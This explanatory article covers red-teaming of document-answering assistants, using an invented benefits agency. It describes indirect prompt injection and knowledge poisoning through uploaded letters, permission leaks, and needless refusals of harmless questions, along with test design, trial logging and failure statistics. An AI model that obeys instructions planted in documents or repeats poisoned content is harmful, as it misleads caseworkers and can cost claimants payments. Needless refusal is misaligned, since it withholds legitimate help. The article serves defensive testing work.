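# Red-Teaming Assistants That Answer from Documents: What the Results Show About Robustness

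## Assistants that answer from documents, and the ways they fail

A retrieval-based assistant is a language model system that searches a collection of documents, its corpus, and writes an answer from what it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training and leaves out an organisation's private files. With a search system attached, the model needs no retraining to answer from a circular that arrived this morning.

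Red-teaming a system means trying to make it fail in order to find and record its weaknesses. With an ordinary chatbot, the tester does this through the questions they ask. An assistant that answers from documents can also fail because of what is in those documents, and the people who write them are often not the people who ask the questions.

At a hypothetical benefits agency, an assistant answers caseworkers' questions from 40,000 documents: regulations, internal guidance, case notes, and letters that applicants upload with their claims. Applicants never talk to the assistant, but they can add text to its corpus, and so can the landlords, employers and doctors whose letters they attach. Caseworkers may read only their own district's case files. The assistant can draft letters and add notes to case files. A caseworker asks it how long a person on housing support can stay abroad before payments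 stop. The agency's guidance sets the limit at four weeks.

### One question, from the archive to the answer

Long before the caseworker types anything, software extracts the text of each file, cuts it into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The default settings in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, produce passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each overlapping the next by 400. If every agency document were 2,000 tokens long, each would produce four passages, and the corpus would produce 160,000. Because of the overlap, a sentence from the middle of a letter usually appears in two passages.

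Anyone who can add a file can influence the assistant's answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines resource control as an attacker's ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. Applicants have this control over their own letters. The agency's engineers also have influence, because if their extractor copies white text from a white page, the index will include words that no caseworker can see.

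When a caseworker asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding too and ranks the passages by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which approaches 1 as the two embeddings get closer to pointing in the same direction. A passage can match without sharing the question's words. In an example from OpenAI, a sentence about the first lunar landing scores 65% for similarity of meaning to "When did we go to the moon?" and 0% for shared keywords. By default, the search returns ten of the agency's 160,000 passages. The caseworker affects which ones are returned by how they word the question, and an outsider can affect it by writing text that resembles the questions caseworkers are likely to ask. In newer designs that Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, a language model breaks a complex question into several searches, and each search gives a planted passage another chance to be returned. A permission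 filter also has to remove passages the caseworker isn't allowed to read at this stage.

Software then assembles the input for the model F from the question q, the passages R(q, D) that the search found in the documents D, and an instruction prompt P. This notation comes from *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey of attacks and defences. The agency wrote the prompt and the caseworker wrote the question, but almost anybody may have written part of the passages.

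Last, the model writes its reply. If it can call tools, some of its output can trigger actions, such as adding a note to a case file. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the possible harm then extends to anything an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Why a letter can work as an instruction

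Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They liken the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks relying on the comparison is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because they fix in advance which part is the command, so the data can never run. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

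*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags developers use to separate system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning and material from tools, each with its own authority. The tag on outside content means, roughly, that the model should use the content but never obey it. The researchers measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that style outweighs the tag, so a model treats a command in a web page as the user's if it sounds like the user. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed. If a paragraph in an applicant's letter is written like a caseworker's request, the model can give it a caseworker's authority.

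The same work distinguishes two reasons a model may ignore a planted instruction. The model may treat the document as data, in which case rewording the instruction should make no difference. Or it may have learned from training to recognise that familiar attack, in which case a reworded version may get through. Both kinds of model pass a test made of familiar attacks, so the results don't show which kind was tested.

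*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, a 2024 study of nine models, found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning produced reliable separation while keeping the model useful. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts to build such a mechanism into the model by rotating the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word enters the network differently as data and as instruction. Even perfect separation would not protect against a false statement in a letter, because the statement is data, not an instruction.

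### What testers look for

An unsupported answer is one that the retrieved passages do not back up. Suppose the caseworker asks how many hours a student on housing support may work, no document covers it, and the assistant replies "twelve a week" from its training. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) call this a grounding violation. They count it as a failure even when the answer is right, because an assistant that answers this way will also give confident false answers where what it learned in training is wrong. They test for it with questions whose answers they have checked are missing from the corpus. In the terms of *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants for business use, a response can also be faithful to its evidence but incorrect, for instance when it says that evidence is missing on a question it should have answered.

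*WinSyn* (2026), a method for evaluating such assistants, includes the instructions for a model that scores faithfulness. The model splits an answer into claims, marks each as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the passages, and computes (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / total. An answer with two supported claims, one partially supported and one unsupported scores 2.5/4, or 0.625. The score does not measure whether the passages are true.

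That gap matters for the next failure, in which the assistant repeats false content from a document. Suppose an uploaded letter contains a paragraph laid out like an agency circular that gives the limit abroad as twelve weeks, and the assistant passes "twelve weeks" on to the caseworker. The answer is faithful to the letter but wrong. Planting such a falsehood on purpose is called knowledge poisoning. Old guidance left in place causes the same error without an attacker, and OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a file for a short period after it is deleted.

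An indirect prompt injection uses instructions hidden in a document to change the assistant's task, whereas a poisoned passage supplies a false fact while the assistant does its original task. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that reads a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. At the agency, a letter might contain a hidden instruction to describe the applicant's papers as complete, and the caseworker would get a summary that doesn't mention the missing payslip.

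Disclosure is the release of material beyond what the rules for it permit. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what its disclosure policy allows. Disclosure can also happen without an attacker, as when a caseworker asks about an address and receives a line from another district's fraud file. In the search product that Microsoft documents, the filter compares the caller's identity with permission data stored in the index, so a permission that an administrator withdraws still works until the index is next synchronised. Confidentiality labels can also be lost when software splits a document into passages, because the filter will not apply to a passage unless the software copies the label to it.

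The remaining failure is a needless refusal or an empty answer. For example, a caseworker might ask for an applicant's last address, and the assistant might decline because the retrieved letter describes threats from a former partner. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper, counts any refusal of a harmless question as over-refusal, even if the search retrieved harmful material. Do Rosario and colleagues found a simpler form in pilot runs, where an assistant abstained even though the retrieved passages contained the answer. Attackers may also try to stop an assistant from answering, and Xu and colleagues classify attacks that do this as attacks on availability.

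Refusals complicate all the other counts, because an assistant that declined every question would never invent a rule, repeat a lie or leak a file. An agency needs an assistant capable of what *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls selective refusal, which means answering when the passages suffice and declining when they are contradictory, incomplete or otherwise defective. How cautious the assistant should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the scoring used by Do Rosario and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p exceeds k/(k + 1). They set k at 4, so the threshold is 80%. No experiment can settle the choice of k, but an agency whose wrong answers can stop somebody's rent money might prefer 9,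 which raises the threshold to 90%.

### Robustness, and the terms of a test

Robustness, in the technical rather than the legal sense, is the degree to which an assistant keeps working properly under adverse conditions. Some of these conditions are ordinary errors, such as misspelt questions, badly scanned letters and circulars that disagree. These occur at whatever rate daily work produces them, so the agency can learn most of what it needs to know about them from average performance on realistic cases. An attacker, however, deliberately searches for inputs that make the assistant fail. If the assistant mishandles one phrasing in ten thousand, caseworkers will seldom meet it, but an applicant who finds that phrasing can use it every time. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, and report that systems optimised for accuracy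 alone tend to do poorly against adversaries. Accuracy on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant will withstand attacks.

A claim that an assistant withstands attack means little without a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, how many tries they have, and what counts as success. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds one item to the corpus but cannot read the rest of it. The attacker has no access to the inner workings of the search system or the model, but can make a limited number of queries to the embedding service. The attack succeeds if an ordinary question retrieves the item and the system carries out the item's instruction. An applicant is in a similar position to this attacker. Chang and colleagues fault earlier studies for ensuring that the malicious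 text reached the model, which shows what happens after retrieval but not whether the text would be retrieved. A curious caseworker who probes for other districts' files requires a different threat model, in which the attacker plants no document and can ask as many questions as fit in a working week.

Testers can check a system against a threat model with a fixed suite, a set of cases that they write in advance and run unchanged. A fixed suite is easy to repeat and makes it easy to compare two versions of a system. Muhamed and colleagues object that such sets lose relevance over time, that developers tune models to them, and that they eventually become too easy to distinguish between good models. They also prove a bound on the error of a fixed set's estimate. Once the drift between the original cases and present conditions reaches the error testers will tolerate, the bound guarantees nothing,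 however many cases the set contains.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the system's defences and replies. How quickly attackers learn depends on the feedback they get. An applicant who would learn slowly from decision letters alone can learn in an afternoon by renting the same commercial product and practising at home.

A person, a rule or another model must then judge whether each attempt counts as a failure, so the failure count depends on those judgments. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for the vendor of one of the products they compared, used three models from different companies as judges and took the majority verdict. Each judge belonged to the same model family as one of the systems being tested. The researchers describe the panel as a way to reduce bias and do not claim that it is independent.

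Testers also need to define carefully what they are testing. The permission filter, the passage labels and the limits on tools all sit outside the model, and Xu and colleagues note that better model alignment does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning or the extraction of private knowledge. A developer's published score measures the model with other people's documents and settings. The agency runs a system version, meaning one exact combination of model, instructions, corpus snapshot, search settings, filters and permissions. Each letter that an applicant uploads changes the corpus and so creates a new version.

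## How a red-team exercise is designed, run and recorded

Every new letter changes the system, so a red-team exercise begins by freezing one version. The agency's engineers copy the index on a given morning and record every other part of the system version. If a supplier hosts the model, they ask for a dated release, because the supplier may replace the model behind an undated name. If they skipped this step and an attack worked on Monday but not on Thursday, the testers couldn't tell whether the cause was chance, a new circular or a supplier's update.

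Experienced teams mostly test whole products. Microsoft's AI Red Team has reported on 80 operations covering 100 products since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24% of the products were models, and the rest were apps and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%). In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) describe the methods of Google's equivalent team and explain this emphasis. They say the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions or access sensitive information.

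### The attacker, the failures and the cases

The testers next define the threat model. Google's testers do this before they work out how the attacker might proceed. For the agency, the attacker might be an applicant who can upload five letters to one claim, can't see the corpus or the assistant's replies, and has three months. The attack succeeds if a caseworker's screen shows a false rule, or a summary that doesn't mention that a payslip is missing. Testers who delay writing this down can easily assume too capable an attacker. A tester with inside knowledge of how the agency numbers its circulars may copy that style into a planted letter, and if the letter works, the team will have to argue about whether an applicant could have known the style.

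The team also decides in advance which failures count and how serious each is, because it is hard to call a failure critical a week before launch. At the agency, revealing a protected address or altering a case file might be rated critical, a wrong rule about payments high, an unsupported but harmless remark medium, and a needless refusal low. A refusal that delays an emergency payment would be rated higher. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) also recommends tying results to decisions, such as blocking a release, asking for further review or opening an incident. Zhou based the framework partly on work on a knowledge-base assistant in a clinical research platform, where a wrong answer about procedure can lead to an audit finding.

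The testers then build test cases. Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) write in *RAG-TESTER* that a test case for a retrieval-based assistant needs at least a corpus, a question and an expected outcome. The outcome may be a reference answer, a list of facts the answer must include, the passages the search should return, or a refusal if the corpus holds no answer. A red-team case at the agency also needs an account from which to ask the question and a list of the available tools.

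Cases about questions vary what the caseworker types. The question may contain a misspelling or a false assumption, or ask about a rule that no document covers. Maiztegui and colleagues generate unanswerable questions either by asking a model for questions about matters missing from a document or by taking questions from a different document. The agency could not rely on the second method because all its documents sit in one index, so the assistant might well find the other document too. Somebody has to check that the answer is absent.

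To test how the assistant handles documents, testers vary what an outsider uploads, such as a letter with a false rule or a hidden instruction. They also vary the file format, because the text extractor processes scans and word-processor files differently. To test permissions, they ask the same question from accounts in two districts, and ask it again just after an administrator has withdrawn access. Zhou suggests adding fictitious names, addresses and record numbers in realistic formats to the corpus. A simple program can then detect leaks by finding these details in answers where they don't belong. To test tools, testers check the case file for a new note, because the assistant's reply may not mention it.

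Each attack also needs a harmless control. For the letter that gives the limit abroad as twelve weeks, the control is the same letter without that paragraph. If the assistant still answers "twelve weeks", the paragraph was not the cause. Other controls are harmless letters that resemble attacks, such as one from an applicant who asks the agency to disregard an earlier letter because it gave the wrong date. A filter that blocks this letter makes the assistant safer but harms the applicant's claim.

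### Exploring, repeating and fixing

After running the prepared cases, the testers explore freely and follow up whatever looks odd, because nobody can write all of an attacker's probes in advance. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacking AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people, and contrast it with the reproducible exploits of ordinary security work.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers repeat any attack that succeeds in fresh sessions, changing nothing else. They then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the question, the account or the position of the planted paragraph, to help locate the fault. Maiztegui and colleagues list possible sources of a wrong answer, including text extraction, where the software splits the text into passages, the embeddings, the search, prompt assembly and the model itself.

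Triage means sorting failures by cause and severity. Fifty failures may share one cause, and a team that counts them separately will misjudge both the system and its own progress. In *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) treat two failing questions as one fault when the passages they retrieve overlap enough. They measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of passages the two sets share divided by the number of distinct passages across both, and set the threshold at 0.8. On one financial collection, this reduced 7,141 failures of a single kind to 1,778 faults.

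Kim and colleagues' system retrieved three passages per question, so two questions pass the rule only if the system retrieved identical sets for both. Two different sets of three share at most two of four distinct passages, which scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues report that moving the threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 hardly changed their results, but with only three passages per question it could hardly have changed them. At the agency, where a search returns ten passages, two questions that share nine would score 9/11, or 0.82, and count as one fault.

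Engineers then fix the fault, and the testers retry the original attack, along with reworded versions and the harmless controls. They need more retries if the attack rarely worked before the fix. If it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, a rate of about 10%, five retries would all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵) even if the fix had no effect. Forty retries would all fail less than 2% of the time.

### Where to test, who tests, and when to stop

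Testers can plant letters and trigger tools on a staging copy without hurting anyone, but the copy may differ from the live system in ways that matter, for instance if its permission data synchronises on a different schedule. On the live system, a planted letter could reach a caseworker who is deciding a real claim. Google's rules of engagement restrict its red team to systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages, and forbid any contact with real customer data, so the team creates synthetic accounts to attack. The agency could do most of its testing on a staging copy filled with invented case files, then run a few harmless permission checks on the live system to see whether the filters behave the same way. Zhou also describes a shadow deployment, in which the assistant runs alongside the existing process and the organisation records its answers without acting on them.

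Insiders know the agency's forms and habits, but they also share its blind spots, and some of them will be evaluating their own work. Zhou recommends dividing responsibility among developers, an independent testing group and subject experts. Google's AI specialists also work with its conventional red team, because a real attacker will take the easiest route. At the agency, the easiest route might be a stolen caseworker password.

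Programs can test far more than people can. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the same number of queries for each. The paper's own program altered known attacks step by step and kept those that exposed a weakness or added something new. It found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, against 12 for human experts and 23 for AdvPrompter, an earlier automated tool. To do this well, the program needed one constraint that required variety, which stopped it from producing endless versions of the same attack, and another that required findings in all six categories tested.

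The result is strong evidence for automation, but it comes from a model that did not search documents. A former caseworker knows which wrong answer would make a tenant lose their home, and may know which attachments busy colleagues only skim. It makes sense for people to look for new kinds of attack and for programs to vary and repeat the attacks people find.

Wei and colleagues' program stops when it has used up its budget or when further searching adds little coverage. The second rule is risky for a human team, because a week without new findings may mean only that these testers have run out of ideas. The agency would do better to fix the number of tester-days in advance and reserve a share for each threat model. It might stop early if a critical failure makes further testing of that version pointless.

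### How much of the corpus the tests reach

A team can ask hundreds of questions and leave most of the corpus untouched. Kim and colleagues propose a measure of this, chunk coverage, which is the share of all passages (or chunks) that the search returns at least once during a set of tests:

CC(T) = |⋃ Rₖ(q)| / |C|

Here T is the set of test questions, Rₖ(q) is the set of k passages that the search returns for a question q in T, and C is the set of all passages in the corpus. The union ⋃ counts each passage once, however often it comes up. In their example, every question retrieves the same three passages from a corpus of 100, so coverage is 3% even if each answer scores well. At the agency, 500 questions returning ten passages each could reach at most 5,000 of 160,000 passages, or about 3%, and only if no passage came up twice.

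To raise coverage, the tester lists the passages that no question has retrieved and has a language model write a question aimed at each. The tester then runs these questions and updates the list. This takes little effort because it doesn't need reference answers. Kim and colleagues tried the coverage measure on one clinical and four financial collections. Choosing questions by coverage reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than choosing them at random.

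Attainable coverage is the share of passages that the researchers reached by running every question they had. That share was only 13% to 38%, so half of the attainable coverage was between 7% and 19% of a corpus. The search does not always return the passage that a question was written from. In the clinical collection, a model had written questions specifically to reach passages that earlier questions had missed, yet all 1,709 questions together retrieved only a quarter of the 2,160 passages.

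Maiztegui and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the parts of a document from which testers have written questions. Their generator also favours hard-to-read passages and adds questions that have no answer in the document. Across 72,000 runs on 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, it exposed 21,633 failures, 6.6% more than a simpler generator. Because the generator combines three techniques, the total doesn't show how much coverage contributed.

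Kim and colleagues give more direct evidence that coverage helps to find faults early. They scored each ordering of the questions by how soon distinct faults appeared, and report that ordering by coverage improved the score by 10% to 25% over random order. The results for the four financial collections fit that range. On the clinical records, three of the five measures improved by about 20%. Of the other two, which both concern whether the passages support the answer, one rose by less than 1% and the other fell by about 3%. The researchers suggest that the model writing the clinical questions was too weak. When they used a stronger one, coverage beat random order on every measure.

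Kim and colleagues stress that high coverage doesn't show whether the search returned the right passages or whether the answers were correct. They also don't recommend aiming for 100%, because some passages are boilerplate. The measure has further gaps for red-teaming. It counts each passage once, regardless of what else the search returned, so it can miss problems that arise only when two passages are returned together, such as an uploaded letter and a circular it contradicts. The agency's 160,000 passages form about 12.8 billion pairs. Coverage also depends on the account, since the filter hides different passages from different caseworkers. Finally, it can't account for documents that aren't in the corpus yet, such as a letter an attacker will write next month.

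### Turning a discovery into a regression test

Zhou describes a two-stage practice. During exploration, people or programs search for inputs that make the assistant break its rules. During consolidation, the team turns some of the successful attacks into reproducible cases and adds them to a frozen suite as regression tests, which check that a fault has not come back. From then on, the team can check in seconds for a failure that took a tester two days to find.

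Zhou would run the suite automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking change, and after major updates to the corpus. Because letters arrive all day, the agency has to decide which updates count as major, and it may find it easier to run the suite every night. The model's wording varies, so the tests check conditions rather than exact wording: the answer gives four weeks, contains none of the fictitious addresses and triggers no tool.

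A regression test for a planted letter can also pass because the model never saw the letter. This happens if engineers leave the letter out when they rebuild the index, or if a ranking change pushes it below the results the model receives. The test should therefore first check that the search returned the letter, and report "not retrieved" as a separate result.

A fixed suite of attacks makes versions comparable, catches old faults that an update has brought back, and gives an auditor something to rerun. It is poor at finding new faults, so Zhou advises adding newly discovered attacks regularly.

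### What the standards offer so far

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases and research and found major open questions about what red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", and they offer a bank of questions to help teams plan an exercise.

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are developing a standard for red-team exercises as part 7 of their *Artificial intelligence* testing series. Its scope includes planning and running an exercise, and documenting and reporting the findings. They registered the project in April 2025. In August 2026 the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. Part 8 will build on part 7 and deals with systems that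 take in and produce text. Singapore proposed part 8, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, which adds that such standards typically need several years of review and balloting. A working group has prepared a draft of part 8, according to its ISO/IEC page, *Artificial intelligence*.

Two related standards already exist. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), applies general software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. In Europe, ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before release and calls for operators to test again before deployment. *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, published by HackerOne, which sells independent testing, notes that the standard also encourages using independent testers. Until part 7 appears, the agency will have to design its own record.

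### One trial, written down

Google's rules require a detailed log of everything that happens in an exercise. The log can be audited, which protects the testers and the live systems. It also lets the defenders tell the exercise from a real attack, and afterwards both sides compare it with what the defenders noticed. Even without a legal duty to keep records, an agency needs the details of each attempt if it wants to learn from a trial a year later. The following record describes an invented trial at the benefits agency.

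| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Model release of 30 September 2026; prompt 14; index snapshot of 3 November, 06:00, plus one planted letter; ten passages per search; filter rules 8; tools: draft letter, add note | Whether the result applies to the system now in use, and which change later removed the fault |
| Date | 4 November 2026, 10:42 | Whether the trial came before or after a fix, and which entries in the server logs belong to it |
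| Tester | Tester 3, outside contractor, using a test caseworker account in the North district; applicant threat model | Whether the attack needed inside knowledge, and whom to ask about it |
| Question | "How long can someone on housing support stay abroad before payments stop?" | Whether an ordinary question sets off the failure or only an odd one |
| Planted document | Letter 22, uploaded to an invented claim through the public portal; one paragraph, laid out like a circular, gives the limit as twelve weeks; original file kept | Whether a real applicant could have submitted it, and whether a new filter would catch it |
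| Passages retrieved | Ten, in order, with full text: letter 22 first, the official guidance (four weeks) third, eight others | Whether the search or the model was at fault |
| Filter decisions | Removed two passages from South district case files; allowed letter 22 | Whether the permission filter worked or simply had nothing to remove |
| Full output | "Someone on housing support can stay abroad for up to twelve weeks before payments stop." Source shown: letter 22 | Whether a second judge would agree with the verdict |
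| Tool calls | None, with both tools available | Whether the harm stopped at the screen or reached a case file |
| Verdict | Failure: repeated false content as fact; two people checked the answer against the guidance | What the team counted as a failure, and who decided |
| Severity | High: a caseworker could give advice that costs a claimant their payments | Why the team fixed this fault before others |
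| Repeat count | 7 failures in 20 fresh sessions; none in 20 with the harmless version of the letter | Whether the failure was a fluke, and how many clean retests would be convincing |

Several fields are useful only in combination. The search returned the official guidance, which contained the right answer, but in this session the model followed the letter instead. Adding more guidance to the corpus would therefore probably not help. Engineers might rank official documents above uploaded ones, or label each passage with its origin, and use the recorded rate of 7 in 20 as a baseline to improve on. If the team had saved only the question and the answer, they might have thought the model made up the twelve weeks and spent a month on the wrong repair.

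Keeping the full output also matters because judges make mistakes, and a team that keeps only the verdict can't mark the answer again if someone disputes the verdict or the agency changes its definition of a failure. But complete records can expose personal data, so Zhou recommends also testing whether the logs mask sensitive content while keeping enough detail about prompts, model versions and outputs for an investigation.

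The team needs to record the same details for failed attempts as for successful ones, including attempts from free exploration, which testers are most likely to leave out. Without these records, a reader who sees seven successful attacks can't tell whether the team made 20 attempts or 2,000.

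## What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the agency's testers upload 300 hostile letters, one at a time, to a copy of one version of the system, and the assistant handles every one correctly. Despite this clean result, its true failure rate may be above zero. An assistant that fails an average of once per thousand attempts would have a 74% chance of handling all 300 letters correctly.

Surgeons faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they were publishing series of keyhole operations with no serious accidents. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had published in 1983. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

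(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test run in twenty would have no failures. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15% against an exact 14%. In the surgical reports they checked, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, but the upper bound still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

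For the agency's 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. If outsiders later make 5,000 similar attempts, a 1% success rate would mean roughly 50 successes.

Fifty is the pessimistic end of the range and shouldn't be read as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds, which people choose out of caution, can backfire in later predictions and decisions. The alternative is to state what one believed before the test (the prior) and update it with the results, but priors meant to be neutral give different answers. One that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an average of about 17 successes in the 5,000 attempts, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 8. An agency deciding whether it could cope with a bad outcome should plan for 50, though that is probably too high as an estimate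 of next year's workload.

Willison (2026) describes a much larger test, in which people tried to extract a secret from an assistant by sending it emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The shortcut puts the upper bound on the success rate at 1 in 2,000, but only for similar emails sent to that assistant, and only if the attempts were independent. Forty versions of one idea from the same person would not count as independent attempts.

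### When 300 trials carry less information

The agency's testers are unlikely to write 300 unrelated letters. They might write 12 templates and produce 25 variants of each. If the assistant resists one variant it will probably resist the next, so the later variants add less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of trials in each group, m, and the correlation between results within a group, ρ:

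design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4

At a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 88 independent trials (300/3.4). The shortcut then gives an upper bound of 3.4%, or up to 170 successes in 5,000 attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this correction as a rough guide, because it concerns variance and doesn't produce a real count of trials. A beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, is better. For the agency's letters, it puts the bound at about 2.0%, or 100 successes. The rough correction therefore sets the bound too high here, but the better bound is still about twice the uncorrected one. If the 25 variants of each template always passed or failed together, the agency would in effect have 12 trials and a bound of 22%.

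The agency can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because the run contains no failures to compare. It would have to use results from an earlier version that sometimes failed, or assume a high value.

Testers also have to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur takes an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Of 328 prompts, four produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive.

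### Many attempts on the same system

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an applicant who uploads five letters has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who uploads a hundred has a 63% chance. An assistant that resists 99% of attacks therefore offers little protection against a patient attacker, if the attempts are independent.

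Repeated attempts on the same target often aren't independent, because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose attacks always succeed on one type of question in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen type still have only a 1% chance of any success. Results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 fall between this case and full independence. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at planting instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, with thinking enabled and extra detectors running, 0.39% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 22 of the 40 scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but 11 did.

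*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over many prompts can shrink far more slowly, as a power law, because the most resistant prompts account for more and more of that average.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They assume that success rates vary across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations, the average attempt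 succeeds 9% of the time. If every request had that success rate, practically all of them would succeed within 100 attempts. Under the beta model, 74% succeed within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore mislead a buyer who expects attackers to keep trying.

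But the formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn. An applicant who finds out why the fourth letter failed will write a better fifth one, so p rises with each attempt. Once a letter works, the applicant can also share it with friends.

Testers get repeated attempts too. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials. If the team stops at each failure, applies a fix that does nothing, and starts a new run, the chance that at least one of ten runs has no failures is about 40%. If the agency reports only that run, the 1% bound no longer holds, so the report should include the abandoned runs.

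*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. The method is like betting that this chance is below a certain level. Winnings grow after each session without a new kind of failure and shrink when one appears. Testers can stop once the winnings are so large that they would be unlikely if the chance were still above that level.

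Li and colleagues tried this on recorded sessions of coding assistants, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. With accurate labels, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. When a cheaper, less accurate labeller did most of the labelling and only a sample of sessions received accurate labels, 896 accurate labels were enough, but the test took 8,943 sessions. The method requires that the tasks come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way, so it is suitable for a caseworker's ordinary questions but less suitable for attacks, because attackers pick whatever works.

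### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound shows which failure rates remain plausible, but not how much the test should alter a decision. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses: the system has an elevated failure rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which in most of the examples is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the elevated rate divided by its chance under the acceptable one:

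Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 means that the test provided no evidence. If the agency's 300 trials are treated as independent, and the elevated rate is 1% and the other 0.5%, the ratio is 0.22. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the elevated rate an 18% chance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, 300 trials without a failure lower that chance only from 50% to 46%.

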